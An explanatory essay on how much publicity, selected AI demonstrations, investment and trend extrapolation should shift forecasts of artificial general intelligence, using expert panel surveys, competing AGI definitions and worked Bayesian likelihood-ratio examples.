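# Hype and demonstrations as evidence in forecasts of artificial general intelligence

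## What an AGI forecast says, and what counts as hype

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Researchers and companies disagree about the exact definition, whether any current system meets it, and how soon one will. People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a "timeline".

Much of what the public learns about AGI timelines comes through hype, meaning publicity, promises and excitement about AI, whether or not the claims turn out true. Sceptics of near-term AGI argue that impressive demonstrations, investors' enthusiasm and company leaders' promises are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Even if they are right about that, they may misjudge the date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that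 both AI experts and superforecasters (people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) had expected slower progress. Marking every forecast down for excitement is therefore too crude. Forecasters have to weigh each kind of evidence separately, which requires a forecast precise enough for evidence to change.

### A timeline is a set of probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panellists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked them when this would happen, assuming it does. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert probability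 of 80% for the first question. For the second, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The headline figure is 2050, and it holds only if AGI comes this century. Multiplying by 80% removes the "if".

| AGI by the end of | Supposing it comes before 2100 | Without supposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
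| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The right-hand column is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it is still the one a planner needs. The probability in that column reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises evenly between those years. This puts the panel's even-odds date about seven years after its headline date.

Reporting only "2050" also leaves out the chance of about one in five that AGI comes by 2039 and the one-in-five chance that it does not come this century. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI in the 2030s needs the first of those numbers far more than it needs the median. Two forecasters can also give the same median of 2050 but very different ranges. If one puts half of her probability between 2047 and 2053, and the other puts half of his between 2033 and 2085, he considers AGI in 2034 quite possible,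 while she would be astonished by it.

Compounding growth makes the problem worse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, warns that a mean or median prediction may not be much use for decisions. It estimates the yearly growth of "effective compute", the quantity of computing hardware adjusted for better algorithms, by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rate gives a ten-billion-fold increase. At 5 times a year, the increase is roughly ten-million-fold, a thousand times smaller. The yearly rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and a single central figure can't show how much that would change the result.

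A panel's median also doesn't show how much of the spread in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounted for roughly half of the variation across all the questions. When experts disagree, it is worth finding out which of them are closer to the truth and why, but that won't resolve uncertainty that all the experts share.

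### The same word, different events

A forecast date for AGI means little without a definition of AGI. The panel used a demanding one: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional (someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Under this definition, superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The superforecasters' median year, again assuming AGI arrives at all, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'.

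A footnote to the same post gives a different definition. There, the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, and the footnote sets no cost limit. The fuller definition in the main text is the natural one to apply to the forecasts, but a reader who saw only the footnote would have a somewhat different event in mind. The panel also forecast when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI first exists.

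In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a much earlier date. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, so around 2028 or 2029. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

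Hassabis gave a window without a probability, so his forecast is incomplete. If he thinks the chance of AGI arriving inside the window is about 50%, he leaves plenty of room for the 2030s, but if he thinks it is 90%, he leaves almost none. A Chinese-language report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), says that in June he predicted AGI in three to five years, or between mid-2029 and mid-2031. Four months later, the window ran from about October 2028 to October 2029. The near end had moved eight months earlier and the far end twenty. Kanchwala adds that other outlets give different earlier windows, so the exact path is in dispute.

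Shane Legg, another co-founder of the laboratory, does give a probability, but for an easier target. In a December 2025 interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including exceptional feats such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony.

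One forecast gives 50% by 2028 and another about 20% by 2039, but some of that gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Nearly any system that met the panel's definition would also count as minimal AGI, so minimal AGI should be at least as likely as the panel's AGI by any given year. One person could consistently hold both forecasts, but would have to expect a long wait between a system that does what most people can do and one that beats nine professionals in ten at everything. Legg expects no such wait, and in December 2025 he put full AGI between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

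Differences in definition explain even less of the gap between Hassabis and the panel. Hassabis's test of deriving general relativity from the physics of 1911 is, if anything, harder than outperforming a good accountant. The panel's cost limit could delay the date, though probably not by decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a system that cost 80 times as much as human labour would fall to five times in two years. The requirement to cover every occupation might add a further delay. Together, these requirements seem unlikely to explain the gap between 2029 and the 2050s, most of which looks like a real disagreement about the pace of progress.

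Some definitions also put AGI's arrival in the past. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They count a system as AGI if it is general, even if it isn't very good. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, doesn't apply the label even to current systems, because he thinks a truly intelligent machine should learn better than people do from far less reading.

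In September 2026, just after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said that month that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg thought the announcement premature. Without a definition, nobody can settle who was right or score such claims later.

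### Demonstrations, measurements, money and predictions

Public debate about AGI tends not to distinguish between kinds of good news, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra came with several. Within days, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had put the proof into formal language and verified it. This was a demonstration, an instance of an AI system doing a task, chosen by whoever presents it. A genuine demonstration, such as a verified proof, establishes that a system did something at least once. It doesn't establish how often the system fails at comparable tasks, or sometimes even which system deserves the credit. AGI Society notes that the stronger internal model found the proof, so the credit does not belong to Astra alone.

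A measured capability is a result on tasks fixed in advance, with failures counted. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning tests, tried Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) in which the player explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. This gap is a reason to check which set-up produced a reported score. ARC Prize also cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

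Investment is evidence that investors expect a profit, and they can expect a large one without AGI. 澎湃新闻 cites Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis runs, as one reason for his shorter timeline. The supporting facts are a $2.1 billion funding round in May 2026, plans for a first human trial, and the company's claim that its software is more than twice as accurate as its predecessor, AlphaFold 3, on the hardest problems of how drug molecules bind to proteins. Investors who want better drugs could fund all of that even if they thought AGI was fifty years away. The accuracy figure is the company's own measurement of one narrow ability. Neither the funding nor the accuracy figure has much bearing on whether a machine will have the full range of human cognition by 2029.

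Company leaders such as Hassabis, Brockman and Huang also make predictions. They may know about results that outsiders have not seen, but they gain if customers, recruits and investors believe them. A listener cannot easily tell how much of a prediction reflects what they know and how much reflects their interest in being believed.

### How much a piece of evidence should change a forecast

Probability theory has a simple rule for weighing all of this, which buying a used car illustrates. Suppose 60% of cars of a certain age and model are sound. Before looking at one of them, a buyer should estimate a 60% probability that it is sound, which is called the prior probability. The rule uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Here the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

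The seller says that the car runs perfectly. Suppose that sellers of sound cars say this 99% of the time and sellers of bad cars 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, so here it is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65

Dividing the odds by themselves plus one turns them back into a probability, so odds of 1.65 give 1.65 ÷ 2.65, or 62%. The seller's praise has raised the buyer's probability by two percentage points. A mechanic then inspects the car and passes it. If she passes 90% of sound cars and 30% of bad ones, her likelihood ratio is 3, the odds rise to 4.95, and the probability becomes 83%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the mechanic's verdict does not depend on what the seller said.

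Even if the seller isn't lying, his praise is weak evidence because the buyer would have heard nearly the same words about a bad car. The same arithmetic works for AGI once the hypothesis has a definition and a date. With the panel's definition, a date of 2039 and a prior of 20% (odds of 0.25), evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability to 43%, while evidence with a ratio of 1.1 would raise it only to about 22%. Estimating the ratio is hard, and a company's freedom to choose what it shows usually brings the ratio closer to 1.

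### Who counts as a sceptic

Here, a sceptic is someone who doubts that AGI will arrive within about ten years. Such a person may still use AI every day and think it important. The median expert on the panel is a sceptic in this sense, giving about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, the experts on average gave a 70% chance that it would rank at least with electricity. That 70% includes an 11% chance of an effect comparable to the rise of humans. Whether someone is a sceptic also depends on how AGI is defined. Someone can doubt that a machine will outdo nearly all professionals by 2036 and still expect Legg's minimal AGI well before then.

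## The sceptics' argument and how much it proves

Sceptics seldom set their argument out in steps, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. Companies, investors and the press would produce plenty of excitement about AI whether AGI were five years away or fifty.
2. The people who choose what the public sees gain money or standing when the public believes them.
3. A system that succeeds at the task on show may lack the wider competence that a person with the same skill would have.
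4. Earlier waves of excitement about AI did not end in AGI.

The modest conclusion is that excitement, demonstrations and promises should change a forecast only a little. Some sceptics go further and say forecasters should ignore them altogether.

### Who holds which premise

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, comes closest to holding all four. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he recalled heavily promoted technologies, including expert systems, nanotechnology, IBM's Watson, blockchain and the metaverse. He thinks extraordinary hype has been far more common than extraordinary technology. If he is right, hype often isn't followed by the promised result, so hype alone can't show that the result is coming.

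*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that self-driving car companies keep up good marketing until the day they close. An outsider could not tell from the marketing whether such a company was succeeding or about to collapse. The post also notes that some well-known people who now predict early AGI have made bold predictions before and been wrong. Those mistakes are a small part of a long record of failed AI predictions.

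In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender focus on motive, arguing that AGI is a vague label that helps executives raise billions from investors and governments. Their most striking evidence is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That definition is more precise than most, but a very successful narrow product could meet it.

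Mathematicians have issued a similar warning in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which tells policymakers "Don't believe the hype" because technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It advises them to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. Jim Portegies, who convened its working group, gave Scientific American the example of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that the system had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Another co-author, Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, also blames news media and some scientific publications for repeating the industry's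 claims uncritically. The declaration is a warning about sources and gives no date for AGI.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicts that household robots will be "all demo and very little product" and that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. The AGI prediction barely distinguishes him from the optimists. Hassabis would also expect no AGI in those two years, since his forecast range starts in late 2028.

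### Performance and competence

People judge one another's abilities from small samples, and they are usually right. Someone who can interpret at a trial in Portuguese, for example, can also order lunch in Portuguese. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, argued that this habit misleads people when they apply it to machines. They hear that an AI system has performed a task and assume it has the general competence that a person would need to perform it. Brooks later stated this as a law in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: observers immediately estimate a system's competence in related areas, and their estimate is usually far too high.

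*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives two examples of this mistake. Chess programs running on laptops outranked every human who had ever played, but they could explain why a move was good only by showing that it left the opponent with worse options, and they could teach people only by playing against them. Image-labelling software could correctly describe a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could locate the baby only roughly, and a grotesque collage of baby parts could have produced the same label.

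Chess still shows that a machine can surpass every human at a task without bringing general intelligence any closer. The photograph no longer shows a missing ability, because within about a decade chatbots could describe such a picture, point out the baby and recognise a collage. Brooks had not ruled this out, since he wrote that nobody knew how hard the work would be or how long it would take. He also observed that the labelling software was much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. The public was therefore overestimating what the software could do just after specialists had underestimated how fast it would improve, and the specialists' mistake matters more for a timeline.

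Mathematics gives a more specific reason to expect a gap between performance and competence. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can generate enormous numbers of problems and mark every attempt automatically. Skill gained this way may not extend to general reasoning, though Alper and colleagues point out that companies often assume it will. Bookkeepers and hospital managers rarely get an instant and certain verdict on a decision, so this kind of training may do much less to prepare a model for their work.

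The sceptics' premise, though, is only that wider competence *may* be missing. It is missing in a chess engine, which can only play chess. But if one general-purpose model can prove theorems, find security flaws and draft contracts, a narrow trick is a poor explanation of its success, although each ability still needs its own test.

Brooks's scepticism still holds for robots. In mid-2026 he complained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* of "humanoid theater", in which robots perform in "homes" that are really film sets, with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. He counts a demonstration as solid only if it works repeatedly, and he knows of no solid demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. These failures matter a great deal for care work but have little bearing on AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines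 it, because that definition covers only non-physical work.

### No update, or a small one

Hype should leave a forecast unchanged only if its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The sceptics' premise that publicity would be plentiful whether AGI were near or far doesn't establish that, because publicity could still be somewhat more plentiful if AGI were near.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives the panel's AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Publicity on today's scale had a 95% chance of appearing if AGI will arrive by then, and an 85% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, so the publicity raises the forecast to 22%.

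If there were no such publicity, with no launches, excited investors or promises, the forecast would fall. On the same figures, the chance of that silence is 5% if AGI will arrive by 2039 and 15% if it won't, a ratio of one third, which lowers the forecast from 20% to 8%. Most people would agree that silence from every AI company should lower the forecast. Anyone who agrees must also let publicity raise it a little, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the original 20%. Publicity has an 87% chance and silence 13%, and 0.87 × 21.8% + 0.13 × 7.7% = 20%.

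It is therefore wrong to claim that hype should have no effect on forecasts, but the claim that it should have a small effect still holds, at least for publicity alone. A demonstration is different because it also includes an actual result. In 2019 a company could have bought any number of advertisements calling its computer a mathematical genius, but it could not have published a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that he had proved it while working with Claude. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that others have since independently verified the proof.

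Anthropic gains from the publicity, but that does not affect whether the proof is correct. Alper and colleagues recommend that mathematical organisations insist on formal verification of AI results where appropriate, so a verified proof meets a standard that critics of hype proposed. The proof may still shift an AGI forecast less than its fame suggests, depending on how well mathematical ability carries over to other work and how many failures the company did not report.

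### Discounting hype does not make AGI later

A forecaster who decides that publicity is worthless as evidence should leave her forecast unchanged. If she gave AGI by 2039 a 50% chance, she should still give it 50%, and a colleague who began at 20% should stay at 20%. Hype should move them towards a later date only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that hype is *more* likely if AGI is far away. A company with stalled research might advertise harder to keep its investors, but the four premises contain no evidence that companies in general behave this way. The example of the self-driving car companies suggests only that marketing looks much the same before success and before failure.

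The record of earlier excitement has a similar limit. Every wave of excitement before the first AGI fails, by definition, to produce AGI, so people would see an unbroken series of failures whether AGI was one year away or fifty. The failures show that excitement is common without AGI, which supports the first premise, but they can't show how many more failures will follow.

Sceptics need evidence for a late date beyond the fact that companies exaggerate, and they do offer some. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that AGI needs fundamental discoveries that could take decades, and that most AI experts doubt that scaling up large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could produce it. It adds that AI had so far shown little clear effect on productivity and could not yet replace translators. A forecaster can check each of these claims independently of whether companies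 exaggerate.

A claim does not become false because someone profits from it. Hanna and Bender advise readers who hear about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to hide. The answer might reveal a motive, but it couldn't show when AGI will arrive. Hanna and Bender also have something to sell, since they recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article, but that is no reason to reject their argument either.

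### When a launch disappoints

The same rule should apply to bad publicity. GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, quotes Marcus's verdict, "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming", and wonders whether AI would improve much in the near future. Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, cites the muted reaction to argue against people who had predicted AGI by 2027 from "straight lines on a graph". *Notes and updates on GPT-5* reports that some people moved their forecasts to later dates.

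The mood after a launch depends largely on what people expected and what the company chose to release. According to Understanding AI's *Is GPT-5 a phenomenal success*, OpenAI had nothing in early 2025 that could live up to the name GPT-5, so it used the name for a relaunch of ChatGPT as a product. The lack of a dramatically better model was some evidence of slower progress at OpenAI, but the audience's disappointment was not additional evidence.

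Old benchmarks also made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look smaller. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* compares scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. Only 14 points were left to gain after GPT-4, so no model could have repeated the earlier 42-point increase.

The view of AI held by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor became more popular after the launch of GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers that if disappointment with GPT-5 had nudged them towards this view, they might not have understood it. They asked how reliable people's evidence had been if a single product update could change their minds about where AI is heading. They added that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against their view either.

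It is better to decide in advance what a result would mean. In the discussion under *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, its author did this with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles that people find easy. The author said that a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI, that several years without one would show slow progress or none, and that even 100% would not show that a system was AGI. At the time, the best models scored below 5%. Nineteen months later, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. By the sceptic's own test, AI had quickly made progress towards AGI.

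### Capability and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor could dismiss both disappointments and breakthroughs because their main claim isn't about how fast AI improves. They first made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word isn't an insult. They argue that AI changes society only after people turn new methods into products, adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Something different limits the speed of each stage, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades even if capabilities advance quickly. Narayanan gives an example and a measure for each stage in slides for the World Bank.

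| Stage | Example | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Most definitions of AGI belong in the first two rows. A system that met the panel's definition could exist for years before most employers used it. Slow adoption, like excited press coverage, is therefore weak evidence of how far away AGI is. Narayanan and Kapoor even think that people might build AGI without knowing they had. They call their picture the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, so it can't serve as a timeline. They also deny being AI sceptics.

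Slow adoption could still hold back capability. Some systems can do a task but not dependably, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the "capability-reliability gap", and closing the gap may take real-world experience. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that self-driving cars took so long partly because developers needed field trials to collect training data for the next version of the software. If most jobs are like driving, slow adoption would delay AGI itself, which would be a good reason to forecast a later date.

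How far the sceptics' argument applies depends on the kind of work. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, had a licence for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. In mathematics, only about two years passed between AlphaProof's results on competition problems and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematical program can learn from automatic checking, without traffic, customers or the risk of killing anyone. A forecaster should ask whether a given occupation is more like driving or mathematics.

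*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness, that reliability lags behind capability and that institutions change slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's effects. That dispute is mostly about what happens once capable systems exist.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters who distrust publicity often rely on trends instead, but sceptics object to those too. In the ARC-AGI-2 discussion, a reader noted that scores had risen from 0.8% to 4% in about a year. The sceptical author replied that someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow is also on a spectacular growth path, and recalled that *The Economist* had once jokingly projected a razor with 14 blades by 2010. The physicist David Deutsch, whom the author cites, argues more generally that a past trend alone gives no reason to expect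 more of the same. A forecaster needs to explain what causes the growth and why that cause will persist.

The reader's trend would have given too low a forecast. Fivefold annual growth would have raised a score of 4% to about 51% in nineteen months, but the actual score was 95.8%. One success doesn't show that the method is reliable. The reader called forecasting from so few points "a cursed endeavor", and growth at that rate had to stop within two years because scores can't exceed 100%.

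A better-known trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It measures how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the best AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. Williams reports that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Critics dispute whether the measure is much of a guide to other work. Even someone who trusts it has to choose between the two rates. Over the next two years, doubling every seven months would multiply the length by about 11, while doubling every three and a half months would multiply it by about 116.

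A forecaster who has no explanation for a trend can use a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which predicts that things will last about as long again as they have lasted so far. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, there is a 50% chance that the trend is less than half over. The trend has lasted seven years, so it has even odds of lasting until late 2033. There is also a 25% chance that it is more than three quarters over and will end by early 2029. The rule does not justify extending the trend to 2040. It also fails when the present is not a random moment, such as when people notice a trend only because it has just become dramatic.

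Knowing what drives a trend helps much more. For example, Genewein and colleagues' estimate of growth in effective compute depends partly on spending rising 2.5-fold a year. Spending can't grow that fast for long, because it would eventually exceed the size of the economy. When it levels off, effective compute should grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, provided hardware and algorithms keep improving as before. This answers part of Deutsch's objection, since the forecaster knows a cause of the growth and has a reason to expect it to slow.

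Continued growth is a reasonable default for the next few years when its drivers are known and nothing is about to stop them. Someone who predicts a sudden halt needs a causal explanation just as much as someone who predicts growth. Whether the trend leads to AGI is a harder question, and it is the one raised by experts who doubt that scaling will be enough. More computing power could keep raising scores on software tasks without ever producing a good manager.

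### Scepticism about speed and scale

Some people expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, this research to produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task), and superintelligence to transform the world soon afterwards. The philosopher Dan Williams says he is broadly sympathetic to "responsible AI scepticism", which doubts that all this will happen so fast or go so far. This scepticism gives up most of the older arguments about what AI can't do. A responsible sceptic, in his sense, doesn't dismiss AI systems as fancy autocomplete, predict with confidence that progress is about to hit a wall, or suppose that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce.

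He accepts a good deal of evidence from the other side, including METR's trend and the new mathematical proofs. He also cites METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI contributes more to its own progress as it improves. This makes a sudden stop less likely, though human researchers, computing power and experiments could still limit the speed.

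Williams is therefore not necessarily a sceptic about near-term AGI. He could consistently expect a system that meets the panel's definition by 2036 but improves unevenly and changes the economy slowly. His position also doesn't depend on how much companies exaggerate. He thinks that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the enthusiasts are right about the direction of change even if the strongest of these arguments hold. He thinks governments and other institutions should take seriously the chance that the enthusiasts are also right about its speed.

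One of his general reasons for doubt is that the prior should be low. The enthusiasts predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history, within a few years, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This argument is strongest against the predicted transformation. It is weaker against the arrival of AGI by a given year, which would only require today's measurable progress to continue. Enough evidence can also overcome a low prior. A forecaster who starts at 2% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 49 to reach even odds. Four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each would multiply to 81 and raise her forecast to 62%, while four pieces of publicity with a ratio of 1.1 each would leave it just below 3%.

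## How to calculate what a selected demonstration is worth

The likelihood ratios of 3 and 1.1 in the earlier examples were assumptions. A forecaster can calculate the ratio for a demonstration from how often a good system and a poor one would succeed at the task, and how many attempts the company made before it chose one to show. Outsiders rarely know these numbers, so the ones below are illustrative, but the calculation still shows which numbers affect the result and are worth asking the company for.

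### One attempt or the best of twenty

Suppose a company says that its AI agent can plan a business trip. The agent is either reliable, completing the task 90% of the time, or unreliable, completing it 10% of the time. The company announces a public attempt in advance, and the agent succeeds. Success is nine times as likely if the agent is reliable, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

Now suppose the company makes 20 attempts in private and releases a video of one that worked. This is selected evidence, meaning evidence that reaches the forecaster because someone chose to show it. The video may be entirely genuine, but viewers who know about the 20 attempts learn from it only that at least one succeeded. An unreliable agent fails any one attempt with probability 0.9. If the attempts are independent, it fails all 20 with probability 0.9^20, or 0.12, so the chance of at least one success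 is

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

A reliable agent is almost certain to succeed at least once, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.14. A viewer who first thought the two kinds of agent equally likely should be 90% sure that the agent is reliable after the public attempt, but only 53% sure after the video.

The ratio falls as the number of hidden attempts grows, and it gets close to 1 sooner when a poor system often gets lucky.

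| Attempts behind the one success shown | Ratio if an unreliable system succeeds 10% of the time | Ratio if it succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 50 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 2.5 |

If a poor system completes a task once in a hundred attempts, a success selected from 20 attempts is still fairly strong evidence that a system is better than that. If a poor system could never complete the task, even a million attempts would not give the company a success to present. So when a system produces a verified proof of a hard theorem, hidden failures do little to weaken the evidence that it could find such a proof. They matter much more for estimating how often the system succeeds.

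Showing more successes also strengthens the evidence. If the company releases three successes from its 20 private attempts, the ratio rises to 3.1, because an unreliable agent succeeds three or more times in 20 only 32% of the time. If the company had announced three attempts and succeeded at all of them, the ratio would be 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If a viewer learned that the other 17 attempts had failed, the odds would shift towards unreliability by a factor of about 23 trillion. The three videos could be identical in every case, so a forecaster also has to consider how the company came to show them.

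A viewer who gives the single video a ratio of 9 has done the arithmetic correctly but wrongly believes that the choice of what to show had nothing to do with the results. The rule for updating odds in the used-car example is called Bayes' rule, and *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that someone who holds this belief and applies the rule will take displayed results exactly at face value.

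Selection matters to the viewer because the viewer doesn't have all the data. Some statisticians have argued that it shouldn't matter to anyone who uses Bayes' rule. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes Philip Dawid's 1994 argument that the final probabilities already take all the data into account, so they come out the same however anyone chose what to examine. This is true for the company's engineers, who saw all 20 attempts and can count the successes.

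What the company chose between matters even for the viewer. In work the same paper describes, Mandel and Rinott showed that selection affects the answer when every experiment shares one underlying success rate, as when one agent attempts one task 20 times. They contrasted this with experiments whose success rates are independent. Suppose the company had built 20 unrelated agents, let each try once, and shown one that succeeded. The ratio for that agent would still be 9, because the other agents' failures give no information about it, but the video would be poor evidence that the company usually builds reliable agents.

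### From reliability to a date

A forecaster needs a second step, with its own likelihood ratio, to get from an agent's reliability at planning trips to when AGI will arrive. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a good deal more than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. She thinks an agent this reliable would exist today with probability 0.8 if AGI will arrive by 2030, and 0.5 if it won't. She also assumes that the date of AGI affects the demonstration only through the agent's reliability.

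The announced attempt can succeed in two ways, because the agent may be reliable or may be unreliable and lucky. Adding the two gives the chance of success:

AGI by 2030: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

No AGI by 2030: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The ratio is 0.74 ÷ 0.50 = 1.48. Her prior odds of 0.25 become 0.37, and her forecast rises from 20% to 27%.

For the video chosen from 20 attempts, a reliable agent's chance of producing a success is practically 1 and an unreliable agent's is 0.88:

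AGI by 2030: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.976

No AGI by 2030: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94

The ratio is 1.04, and the forecast rises to 20.6%. If she became certain that the agent was reliable, the ratio would be 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 and the forecast would be 28.6%. That is the highest forecast this task can support, because further successful trips would only confirm what she already knew about the agent.

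Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the inputs | After an announced success | After a selected success | If certain of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 20.6% | 28.6% |
| 5 private attempts, not 20 | 27.0% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Unreliable agents succeed 1% of the time, not 10% | 28.4% | 26.1% | 28.6% |
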